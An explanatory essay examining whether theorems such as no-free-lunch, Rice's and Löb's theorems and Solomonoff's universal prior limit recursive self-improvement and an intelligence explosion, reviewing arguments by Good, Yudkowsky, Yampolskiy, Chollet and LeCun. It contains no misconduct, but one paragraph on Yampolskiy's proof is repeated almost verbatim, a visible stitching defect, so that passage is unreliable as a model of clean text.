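# Mathematical Limits on Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: No Free Lunch, Complexity and Undecidability

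## What recursive self-improvement claims, and what a theorem could rule out

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. An intelligence explosion would occur if this process accelerated until the system far exceeded human ability. Researchers have debated since the 1960s whether that could happen, usually by analogy with evolution, economic growth or the history of computing. Some critics argue that mathematics already settles the question, because theorems restrict what any program can learn, compute or verify about itself. To judge their argument, one needs to know exactly what proponents of recursive self-improvement claim and what each theorem restricts.

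### Good's argument and its present form

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than its builders and could design a machine better than itself. Its successor could do the same. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong,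 but this does not count against his argument, which is about what happens once such a machine exists.

Good's argument has a gap even if every machine does design a better one, forever. Ability could still run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, rising at each step but never reaching 2. Good needs the steps not to shrink too fast, and his definition does not guarantee that. He came close to this point when he answered the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no sense in building a machine as clever as a man, since there were easier ways to make human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, then one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. That is a guess about returns, and much of the later debate is about whether it is right.

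The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing premise explicit with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence yields a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, recounts how Chalmers used the thesis to argue by induction from a first slightly better system to a superintelligent one many generations later. Yampolskiy also describes how the thesis could fail. In his hypothetical example, a program that optimises other programs for speed optimises its own code. It gets faster but no better at finding improvements, so the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it finds nothing left to change.

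In the modern version, the improver is an AI system that does AI research, and it may improve its successor rather than edit its own code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that take some part in their own improvement. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose changes to programs and an automatic test scores them, found faster routines for multiplying matrices, and Google has used its discoveries in the infrastructure on which it develops AI. The survey separates work like this, where a fixed outside test defines "better", from open-ended self-improvement, where the system also changes the test. Nearly all the surveyed papers are of the first kind. The survey also uses Anthropic's view that AI systems now carry out research tasks well but are weak at choosing which problems matter, though as a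 frame and not as evidence.

The change from Good's version matters for the mathematics because several of the theorems that critics cite concern a single program running alone, whereas a research laboratory with AI systems has people, chips, experiments and a steady supply of new data.

### How fast the growth could go

A simple equation separates the main cases. Let A be the ability of AI systems at improving AI, with A = 1 for the starting level. Then

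dA/dt = c·A^r

where c sets the pace and r, the returns parameter, is the exponent that says how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. Dividing by A gives the growth rate relative to size, c·A^(r−1). If r is below 1, that rate falls as A rises: growth goes on without limit but slows relative to what the system has already reached. If r equals 1 the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1 the rate rises with A, and A becomes infinite after a finite time.

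If A = 1 at the start, c = 1 per year and r = 1.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)². A is 4 after one year, 16 after eighteen months and 400 after 1.9 years, and it grows without bound as t approaches two years. With r = 0.5 and everything else the same, A = (1 + t/2)², which is 4 after two years and 36 after ten. With r = 1, A is about 22,000 after ten years. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so in the r = 1.5 case something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips or electricity, must limit growth before the two years are up.

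*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a well-known example with r above 1. Suppose that computer speed doubles every eighteen months when human researchers do the work, and that the researchers themselves then run on the computers. The next doubling takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and the series adds up to thirty-six months. Here r = 2, because each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. Yudkowsky does not believe this result, and concludes only that researchers who can reinvest their gains in their own thinking speed should outrun the old trend, unless chips happen to become much harder to improve just when AI takes over the work.

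He calls the opposite case a fizzle. If most search problems are exponentially large, w units of work produce only about log(w) units of improvement, and reinvesting that improvement hardly helps. With w = 1,000 and logarithms to base 2, the first return is 9.97, and adding it to the original thousand raises the next return to 9.98, where it stays. The case between the fizzle and the explosion, which he calls combustion, is roughly exponential growth of the kind that the world economy has shown for decades. His survey of chess programs, chip manufacture and human evolution led him to expect that no single law of returns covers them all. Economists have not settled which case AI research falls under. Chen and colleagues report that one study of four laboratories gave opposite answers under two models.

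Every real process has limits, and the equation can take one in through a further factor:

dA/dt = c·A^r·(1 − A/K)

K is a ceiling on A. When A is much smaller than K, the factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. As A approaches K, growth slows to a stop. The table gives the time in years to reach various levels, again with c = 1 and r = 1.5.

| Ability reached | No ceiling | K = 1,000,000 | K = 10 |
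|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.46 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.28 |
| 500,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | never |

The first doubling takes about seven months under the far ceiling and about eight under the near one, so inferring K from early growth would require very clean data. A ceiling of a million would still allow an explosion, since the system reaches half a million in two years. A proof that some ceiling exists therefore helps a sceptic much less than a proof that the ceiling lies within a modest multiple of human ability.

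### Four kinds of bound

A theorem could restrict self-improvement in four ways, and critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because they have different ones in mind.

A *possibility* bound is a proof that systems of a certain sort cannot produce a better successor at all, so dA/dt is zero in the equation. A *ceiling* bound allows improvement up to some level and no further, which constrains K. A *rate* bound limits how quickly ability can grow for a given amount of work, which constrains c and r. A *guarantee* bound limits how certain anyone can be, before adopting a change, that it is an improvement.

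The equation has no term for the guarantee. A system may improve for years through changes that passed good tests but were never proved correct, which is how people have always improved software. A bound on what can be guaranteed may matter a great deal for safety, because unproven changes can go wrong, without limiting how capable the system becomes.

### Programs, priors and Kolmogorov complexity

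A *program* is a finite text of instructions that a computer follows step by step, for example "read a whole number; print *even* if 2 divides it, and *odd* if not". Because programs are text, a program can read and edit another program's text or its own.

A *universal machine* takes the text of any program together with an input, and produces whatever that program would have produced. Software that runs Python programs is an everyday example. If it is given the even-or-odd program and the number 7, it prints "odd", and if it is given a chess program, it plays chess. An ordinary computer is also universal, as long as it doesn't run out of memory. Rewriting its software therefore never enlarges the set of problems it could in principle solve, because it could have run the new software all along. A rewrite changes which program runs and how soon it gives an answer.

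A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a learner (any procedure that turns data into predictions or actions) assigns to possible worlds before it sees data. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and it lands heads seven times in a row. A learner whose prior gave the two-headed coin a 1% probability should now give it 56%. One whose prior gave it 50% should now give it more than 99%. Both saw the same tosses and reasoned equally well, but they disagree because their priors were different.

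The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because "print 1 a million times" is a short program. The first million digits of π look patternless, but a short program computes them, so their complexity is also low. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. The chance that any program more than 20 bits shorter than the record outputs it is less than one in a million. A string's complexity depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by no more than the fixed length of a translator.

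### Who has argued from theorems to limits

The most convenient list of such arguments is *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a 2015 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It starts from the position that even the possibility of recursively self-improving software is unproven, then gathers obstacles from physics, complexity theory and logic. These obstacles differ in kind, and the paper does not sort them by what they restrict.

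Some are ceilings. The speed of light and quantum noise limit what any computer can do, but Yampolskiy grants that present machines are far from those limits, so K is a long way off. Checkers has a much nearer ceiling, though only for that one game, because it has a complete solution and nobody will ever play better than that solution does.

Other arguments concern the rate of improvement. Most computer scientists believe, without a proof, that P differs from NP, meaning that for some problems a program can check an answer quickly but cannot always find one quickly. Yampolskiy infers that on such problems further gains will come from more hardware, not more intelligence. This goes too far, because the conjecture is about exact answers to every case. Better methods can still give better approximate answers or solve the cases that come up in practice.

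Two of the theorems Yampolskiy lists as obstacles to improvement are, strictly speaking, obstacles to certifying it. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide correctly for every program whether that program's behaviour has some given property, such as being very intelligent. By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently strong and consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

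The boldest arguments are those against the possibility of recursive self-improvement. He cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over all possible problems and which the AI researcher François Chollet has also used to argue against an intelligence explosion. He also reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that the Kolmogorov complexity of a self-improving program grows at most logarithmically with the number of rewrites. Anyone who has the first program and the number n can recover the nth version by running the program, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so even a million rewrites add only about 20 bits.

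Yampolskiy also sketches his own proof. If a program that cannot solve some problem could rewrite itself into one that can, then it could have solved the problem after all, which is a contradiction. This seems to me the weakest item on the list. It works only if "able to solve" already covers everything the program might do after any number of rewrites. In that sense, a newborn is able to do calculus because it could later learn how. The proof also ignores running time, so it treats a program that needs a thousand years as equal to one that needs a second.

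This is probably the weakest item on the list. It works only if "able to solve" includes everything the program might do after any number of rewrites, which is like saying a newborn can do calculus because it could learn to later. It also ignores time, treating a program that takes a thousand years as equal to one that takes a second.

Yudkowsky had made a related complaint about Mahoney's theorem two years earlier. If self-improvement is defined as a rise in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated system, it can be proved to be very slow. But the proof applies to the real world only if a system must do this before it can do anything of consequence, a premise Yudkowsky calls "blatantly false". He raises the same objection to the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who counts a machine as improving itself only if it becomes able to compute things that no ordinary computer can.

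Chen and colleagues describe two newer results. One is a proof that a system which only revises itself internally, a finite number of times, stays within the class of problems it could already compute. The other is an argument by Hector Zenil that language models trained on their own output cannot improve without bound unless they keep receiving new information or acquire a different kind of machinery. Chen and colleagues count these results among the strongest formal work in the field. But they add that AI which improves by bounded steps while people choose the direction is "compatible with every impossibility theorem in the corpus", and that the leading laboratories are arguably already doing this.

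## The no-free-lunch theorems and what they average over

The no-free-lunch theorems, which both Yampolskiy and Chollet cite, show that no method of learning or search does better on average than any other if every possible problem counts equally. David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, proved the best-known version for learning, and he and William Macready published one for search a year later. Nobody in this debate disputes the proofs, but they disagree about what equal average performance across all possible problems implies for the problems that people and machines actually face.

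### Learning from examples

The learning theorem comes from Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. A learner has to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright and whether it smells. These three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of bowl and, if they fully determine the taste, 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty. Suppose the learner has tasted six kinds. Either of the other two could be tasty or not, so four of the 256 rules agree with everything it has tasted. Whatever it predicts about the two remaining kinds, it gets both right under one of these rules, one right under two, and neither right under the last. Averaged over the four rules, its error on the untasted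 kinds is 1/2.

The same count applies to every learner. A learner that looks for patterns averages 1/2, and so does one that works out the most plausible answer and predicts the opposite.

Wolpert's general version also covers cases where the same input sometimes has one label and sometimes the other. Suppose there are m possible inputs and two labels, and the learner sees n examples, with n less than m. Every learner's expected error on inputs outside the sample is then exactly 1/2, averaged over all possible relations between inputs and labels, with equal weight, and over the samples that each relation could produce.

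The restriction to inputs outside the sample matters because, over all inputs, a learner can do better by remembering. In the oatmeal case, a learner that remembers its six bowls is wrong about one kind in eight on average, while a coin-tosser is wrong about four. Wolpert excludes the sampled inputs because he thinks unseen ones are the natural test of generalisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not convinced that this is the better measure when labels are noisy, since the learner then still has something to estimate about inputs it has seen.

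The tie between learners also depends on how errors are scored. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert reported that it holds when an answer is either right or wrong, but fails for squared error. For example, if the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a learner that always answers 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 every time, while a learner that answers 0 or 1 averages 1/2.

### Searching for a good answer

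In a search problem there is a finite set of candidates, and an unknown function f gives each candidate a score from a finite set. With X candidates and Y possible scores there are Y^X such functions. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, define a search algorithm as a rule that takes the list of candidates tried so far, with their scores, and returns a new candidate to try. Their theorem is that for any two algorithms a and b, any number of tries m, and any sequence d of m scores,

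Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

where the sum runs over all functions. It follows that any measure of performance that depends only on the scores has the same average for a and b. A method that always moves towards better scores ties with one that always moves towards worse ones. The theorem counts distinct candidates tried, so it has no bearing on which method runs faster on a clock.

The proof goes by induction on the number of tries. On the first try, whichever candidate the algorithm picks, each score occurs in the same number of functions. Suppose the tie holds after m tries. The functions that agree with the scores so far can still take any value on the untried candidates, so whichever one the algorithm picks next, each score again occurs equally often. The scores already seen carry no information about the next one, so no rule for using them can help.

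The smallest useful example has three candidates in a row, each with a score of 0 or 1, which makes eight possible functions. The task is to find a 1. One function has none, and the table shows how many tries each of three searchers needs on the other seven. The searcher in the last column starts with a plan to go left to right, but if the first candidate scores 0, it rewrites the plan and jumps to the right-hand end.

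| Scores, left to right | Left to right | Right to left | Rewrites its order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 1 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all seven | 11/7 | 11/7 | 11/7 |
| Average over 001, 011 and 111 | 2 | 1 | 5/3 |

Every other order also averages 11/7, or about 1.57 tries. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the general formula. With N candidates, n of them good, any searcher that never tries the same candidate twice needs (N + 1)/(n + 1) tries on average. Here N is 3, so the average is 2 tries for the three functions with a single 1, 4/3 for the three with two 1s, and 1 for the function with three, which again totals 11 over the seven functions. With a million candidates and one good one, every such searcher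 averages 500,000.5 tries.

The rewriting searcher would still have no advantage on a task that gave it more to react to than the zeros it sees before it stops. Suppose a searcher has two tries to find as many ones as possible, and goes to the middle after a 1 and to the far end after a 0. It still finds exactly one on average, like every other searcher.

A program that rewrites its own search rule in response to what it finds is, as a whole, still a rule that takes the history so far and returns the next candidate, so Wolpert and Macready's definition of a search algorithm includes it. If all functions were equally likely, no amount of rewriting would make the program search any better, and the theorem would limit what self-improvement could achieve. But the same limit would apply to human researchers, since they also choose what to try next based on what they have seen.

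### Where the tie breaks

The last row of the table shows what happens when the searcher knows something about the function. If scores never fall from left to right, the only functions containing a 1 are 001, 011 and 111. Searching from the right then always finds a 1 on the first try, while searching from the left takes two tries on average. If scores never rise from left to right, the results are reversed.

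Even a small chance that the function is one of those three can be enough to favor one method. Suppose that chance is 10%, and there is a 90% chance that the function is any of the seven with equal probability. Searching from the right then takes 1.51 tries on average, and searching from the left takes 1.61. In general, a method's average performance is the sum, over all functions, of each function's probability multiplied by the method's performance on it. Wolpert and Macready describe this as how well the method is "aligned" with the problems. On this view, decades of work on the travelling-salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) have produced methods aligned with the routes that researchers care about.

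Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, as Igel and Toussaint explain. This means that whenever the set contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling the same scores among the candidates. The set {001, 010, 100} is closed, and every search order needs two tries on average to find the 1. The set {001, 011, 111} is not closed, because shuffling 001 gives 010, which is missing.

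Closed sets are rare. In the example, for each possible number of ones, a closed set must contain either all the functions with that many ones or none of them. The number of ones can be zero, one, two or three, which gives four groups of functions, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. With four candidates, 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets are closed. With ten, 2,047 are closed, out of a total that has 309 digits.

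These counts prove less than they seem to, because they treat every set of functions as equally likely, which is the kind of assumption people object to in the original theorem. The real world might present one of the rare closed sets. Igel and Toussaint have a better argument against this possibility. In most real problems some candidates are neighbours, and the scores of neighbours can differ only by a limited amount. On a map of heights, for example, a point one step from the beach is never at the altitude of a summit. Shuffling the heights would produce maps that break this rule, so the set of realistic maps is not closed. They also extend the condition to functions with unequal probabilities. Every pair of methods ties on every measure of performance only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other are equally probable. For maps, this would mean that a real landscape is no more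 likely than the same heights scattered at random.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts that the world's problems are not uniformly distributed. He writes that the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating a uniform distribution, which he uses as a tool for proving other things. But he denies that non-uniformity alone justifies any particular algorithm. Averaged over all possible distributions of problems, algorithms again perform equally well, because for every distribution that favours searching from the right there is another that favours searching from the left. To justify an algorithm, one has to know the structure of the problems and build it into the method.

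So for almost any realistic class of problems, some methods are better than others, and choosing a better one takes knowledge of that class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further in criticising the uniform average. Giving equal weight to every labelling of the oatmeal bowls makes each label an independent fair coin toss, so six labels are no evidence about the other two. They conclude that using the uniform distribution is, in effect, explicitly assuming that learning is impossible. They still hold that every purely mechanical procedure from data to conclusions must have some inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well.

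### Keeping the version that did better

A self-improving system needs a way to decide which of its versions to keep, and an obvious one is to test them and keep the best. Machine-learning researchers routinely do this by cross-validation, in which they train several methods on part of the data, test them on the rest, and keep the one that does best. Wolpert considers a scientist who instead always keeps the one that does worst, which he calls anti-cross-validation. By the learning theorem, the two strategies perform equally well on average over all possible targets.

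Wolpert and Macready have a related, stranger result. Suppose two search algorithms have run on a problem for a while, and only one will continue. One policy is to continue with the algorithm that has done better so far, and another is to continue with the one that has done worse. If the problem is fixed and one averages over all algorithms that would have produced the observed results, both policies do equally well afterwards. Justifying the first policy therefore requires an assumption about the algorithms as well as any assumption about the problem.

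This result is less damaging than it sounds to systems that improve by testing their own variants, because it averages over every algorithm consistent with the results so far, including all those that search sensibly up to the moment of comparison and then do something arbitrary. A real system's variants are mostly small modifications of a program that already works, and plenty of experience shows that such programs keep behaving roughly as they have so far. Wolpert and Macready say that nobody knows exactly which set of algorithms would make the sensible policy superior. Wolpert adds that hardly any scientist would prefer anti-cross-validation, and that "nobody debates" the assumption behind cross-validation, though it is hard to write down.

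Two methods with equal average performance can also carry different risks. One could beat the other by a wide margin on a few functions and lose by a little on many. Wolpert thinks such a difference might eventually provide a justification for cross-validation, though nobody has found one.

What these results limit is the guarantee. Without assumptions, there is no proof that the version which won yesterday's tests will win tomorrow's.

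### Chollet's inference and the replies

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, starts from the theorem, which he states as "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He concludes that general intelligence does not exist and that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. In his view, humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. He therefore argues that an AI designer cannot raise a system's intelligence indefinitely by tuning its brain, any more than a factory can raise its output by speeding up one conveyor belt. The mind, its body and its environment would have to develop together, which he expects to be slow.

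The opening statement is true if "all possible problems" means all functions with equal weight. The next step holds only if "general" means better than chance on that same collection, which consists almost entirely of patternless tables of scores. Good's argument requires only that an ultraintelligent machine surpass people at the intellectual activities people engage in, which are a small and highly structured class of problems. The conclusion about tuning a brain doesn't follow from the theorem, which gives no information about how far any existing brain is from the best possible performance on a structured class.

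Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, called the theorem a trivial statement that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances, and thought that citing it on the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky gave a longer answer in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He compares three ways of predicting coin tosses. One always gives heads a probability of 50%. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession: after M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), or 5/6 after four heads and no tails. A third always assumes that heads comes up 73% of the time.

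A simple calculation illustrates his point. Suppose each predictor scores log₂(1/p) bits per toss, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so lower totals are better. Over 1,000 tosses, the 50% predictor always scores 1,000 bits. Laplace's rule scores about 846 if 730 tosses are heads, about 10 if all are heads, and about 1,005 in its worst case, an even split. So the rule does slightly worse than the 50% predictor on the great majority of possible sequences, as no-free-lunch reasoning requires, but its total there is at most 5 bits higher, and it can be hundreds of bits lower when the coin is biased.

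Yudkowsky then orders predictors by how many kinds of structure they can pick up. The fixed 73% rule can use only one bias, Laplace's rule can learn any bias, and a human can also notice that a sequence repeats every three tosses. At the far end he puts a predictor that uses the universal prior, which nobody could run. Some learners are more general than others in this sense, and the theorem does not rule out moving up the order. He grants that a human would fail in a universe where the past had no bearing on the future, but in our universe the same skills took people from the African savannah to the Moon, while octopuses stayed in the sea.

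He also asks why Chollet's argument would not also rule out humans being far more capable than chimpanzees. This is probably the strongest objection. Averaged over all functions, humans, chimpanzees and coin tosses perform equally well. Since this average does not reflect the difference between humans and chimpanzees, it cannot rule out a similar difference between machines and humans.

Chollet has a stronger argument when he says that a mind needs experience of its environment. Yudkowsky agrees that going from a broad prior to competence at a particular task takes some data, but he points out that it need not take a lot. How much data a system needs, and how quickly it can get it, may well determine how fast AI improves. Chollet could be right about that without relying on the theorem.

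### LeCun, Hassabis and the case for specialists

The argument came back in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said human intelligence only looks general to humans. He cited chess, where machines easily beat people because people lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted the practical lesson of no free lunch, that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it has to learn. But he held that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines (the universal machines introduced earlier) and so could learn anything computable,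 given enough time, memory and data.

Hassabis's point is correct but weak, because any ordinary computer is universal in the same sense, and universality does not determine how long a task would take.

LeCun set out his position more fully with three co-authors in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that humans, with finite memory, time and attention, can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. This is true, since writing down a typical yes-or-no function of 100 yes-or-no inputs takes around 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the world's computers can store. But the same limit applies to any machine that anyone could build, so it doesn't follow that machines will stay near the human level. Goldfeder and colleagues don't claim that they will. They think that people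 are bad at chess in absolute terms and that machines should surpass them in many other fields as well.

Their case against general AI rests on two different arguments, which they present as one idea in different words. First, they cite the no-free-lunch theorem to rule out a machine that is best at every problem. Then they argue that a system which divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each. The energy argument does not depend on Wolpert and Macready's theorem, which does not account for energy or even running time.

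The energy argument has to assume that the tasks have little in common. Suppose a system has 100 units of training to divide among 1,000 tasks. If nothing carries over from one task to another, each task gets 0.1 units. If 60 units go into skills that every task uses, such as reading, arithmetic and programming, and the other 40 are split evenly, each task benefits from 60.04 units, and that figure stays above 60 however many tasks there are. A specialist that used all 100 units on one task would still do better on that task, so Goldfeder and colleagues are right to expect breadth to reduce performance to some extent. The size of the reduction depends on how much the tasks share, which is an empirical question. They report evidence that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity.

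They also allow that a broad system could match the specialists if it specialised internally, for example by sending different questions to different parts of itself, as some large models already do. Software makes this exception a large one, because a system that can write and train a protein-folding program when it needs one can use a specialist without being one.

Instead of general intelligence, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast it learns. AI research is a task humans do, so a system that met their definition could learn to do it better than its makers, which is the premise Good needed. Even a narrow specialist might be enough, because self-improvement requires only skill at improving AI. But AI research may not be narrow. It takes programming,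 mathematics, experimental design and a sense of which problems are worth working on, and Anthropic considers its own systems weak at the last of these. If broad skill takes more resources to acquire, that would slow self-improvement, but nobody has derived from a theorem by how much.

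## How far a learner can improve when the world has structure

When some worlds are more likely than others, some learners do better on average than others, instead of tying as they do under the no-free-lunch theorems. Each distribution of problems has a best possible learner, which no amount of self-improvement can beat. How much this limits a system depends on how far below the best it starts and on which distribution the world's problems follow. Nobody knows that distribution, so theorists have looked for a prior that would work well in almost any world with patterns.

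### Solomonoff's universal prior

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964. Take a universal machine and feed it the results of fair coin tosses as if they were a program. Most random programs write nothing of interest, but some write patterns, and any particular short program comes up far more often than any particular long one. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

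M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over the programs p that make the machine write x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A 20-bit program adds about a millionth to the sum, and a 40-bit program about a trillionth. A string of a million ones has a fairly high probability because a short program can write it, while a typical record of a million coin tosses has almost none. After seeing x, a predictor that uses this prior assigns probability M(x1)/(M(x0) + M(x1)) to the next bit being 1.

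As before, this predictor's error on each symbol is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Its total error over the whole sequence x is at most log₂(1/M(x)). If a program of length L writes the sequence, it adds 2^(−L) to M(x), so the total is at most L bits, however long the sequence is. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the total, because the predictor gave the true symbol a probability of one half or less. It therefore makes at most L wrong guesses. If a 500-bit program can print the binary digits of π, the predictor gets at most 500 of the first trillion digits wrong, even without being given the information that they come from π.

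A similar bound holds for random processes. If a program of length L computes the probabilities of the process, the predictor's expected total loss is at most about L bits more than that of a predictor that knew the process from the start.

These bounds limit the number of errors but don't show when the errors will happen, as *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out. If a sequence is a billion zeros followed by ones, the predictor will almost certainly be wrong when the ones begin. The prior is also impossible to compute exactly, and, like Kolmogorov complexity, it depends on the choice of machine. That choice hardly matters for a string of a trillion symbols but can matter a great deal for a string of twenty, since for any string one could build a machine on which it has a one-bit program.

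In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) take the bounds as proof that general learning is possible if the world has some structure, even if no one specifies which kind. A preference for short programs is also an assumption, as Wolpert would point out, but a much weaker one than knowing in advance which patterns to look for.

### Free lunches for learning and for search

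Lattimore and Hutter proved that under the universal prior some learners beat coin-tossing on inputs they have not seen. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of all but a few inputs, and every label was 1. The rule "everything is 1" has a short program, so its share of the prior stays above a fixed amount however many inputs there are. A rule that makes an exception for one of the unseen inputs has to specify which input, and its share shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. So the learner should predict 1 for the rest. It can do at least as well as a coin in all other cases, so its average error is below 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", because it gives no useful figure for how far below 1/2 the error is.

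Their second result gives a numerical bound on the error rate of a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with the labelled examples and applies it to all other inputs. If there are n inputs, a random fraction θ of them have labels, and the true rule has a complexity of K bits, then for small θ and large n the learner's error rate on the unlabelled inputs is at most roughly 2K/(nθ). With a million inputs, labels for 10% of them, and a rule of 1,000 bits, the bound is 2%, leaving out some constants that they estimate at a few hundred bits each. A more complex rule needs proportionally more examples for the same error rate.

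The examples have to be a fair sample, though. Lattimore and Hutter give the case of the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, where the label is the first digit. If the learner sees the labels of the first eight, which are all 0, the simplest rule is "always 0", and it gets every one of the other eight wrong. If coin tosses decide which labels it sees, it will very likely find the right rule. (Strictly, the example needs a much longer list, because with so few strings the choice of machine matters too much.)

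The gain is smaller for search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, consider functions that are 1 at a single candidate, the needle, and 0 everywhere else. If the needle is the first candidate, a short program describes the function, however many candidates there are. If it is at a patternless position among N candidates, the program needs about log₂ N bits to specify that position. The two functions are shuffles of each other, but the universal distribution gives the one with the shorter program a higher probability, so by Igel and Toussaint's condition some search methods are better than others.

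But Everitt and colleagues also proved that no method, computable or not, finds the maximum in an average number of tries that grows more slowly than N. Needle functions are simple, so the universal prior gives them a fixed share of the probability, and a searcher who keeps seeing zeros learns almost nothing about where the needle is. Suppose the share is one in a thousand, with the needle equally likely to be anywhere. Then a search takes at least 500 tries on average among a million candidates, and at least 500,000 among a billion.

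A separate argument covers every method that a computer can run. A short program could simulate the method on all possible functions and output the one on which it does worst. This worst function is therefore fairly simple, so the prior gives it some weight. If the method takes 100 bits to describe, that weight is around 2^(−100), and the bound requires more than one try only when there are more than about 10³⁰ candidates. A design problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has about that many, and with 130 choices the bound is about a billion tries on average. But this average comes almost entirely from the worst function, which has a probability of around 2^(−100), and the search could be quick in every other case. Everitt and colleagues say the result is mainly of theoretical importance.

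Needle-in-a-haystack functions show that a short description is enough to make a pattern learnable but does not make a good answer easy to find. Improving an AI system requires both predicting how a design will perform and finding one that performs well. A researcher can expect progress on finding a good design only if near-misses score better than bad guesses, as in the structure Igel and Toussaint describe. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the field needs a criterion other than simplicity for identifying which functions are easy to search, but they don't claim to have one.

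### Neural networks and simple data

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, so its relevance to practical AI depends on whether real data have short descriptions and whether practical learners also favour simplicity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested both in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*.

Goldblum and colleagues used trained classifiers as compressors. One can send the labels of a dataset by sending a classifier and the information needed to correct its predictions. This would save almost nothing if the labels were random. They proved that a classifier's advantage over chance on random labels is limited by the length of its description. With a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can save only about 1% of the million bits. On real data, they found large savings for most of the tables they tried and for two standard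 collections of small photographs.

The researchers then converted tables of data, for example on airline delays and advertisement clicks, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The tables have no spatial structure, yet the networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. The researchers also proved limits on the networks' errors that accounted for most of their actual performance. A design for one domain therefore carried over to domains that its makers had not considered.

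In another experiment they wrote a small language of arithmetic expressions for generating number sequences, so that they could measure each sequence's complexity exactly. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, gave simpler sequences exponentially higher probability, and this preference was stronger in larger versions. Some of the preference comes from the architecture, because untrained models with random weights showed it too. GPT-3 could have learned the rest from human text, which is full of simple patterns.

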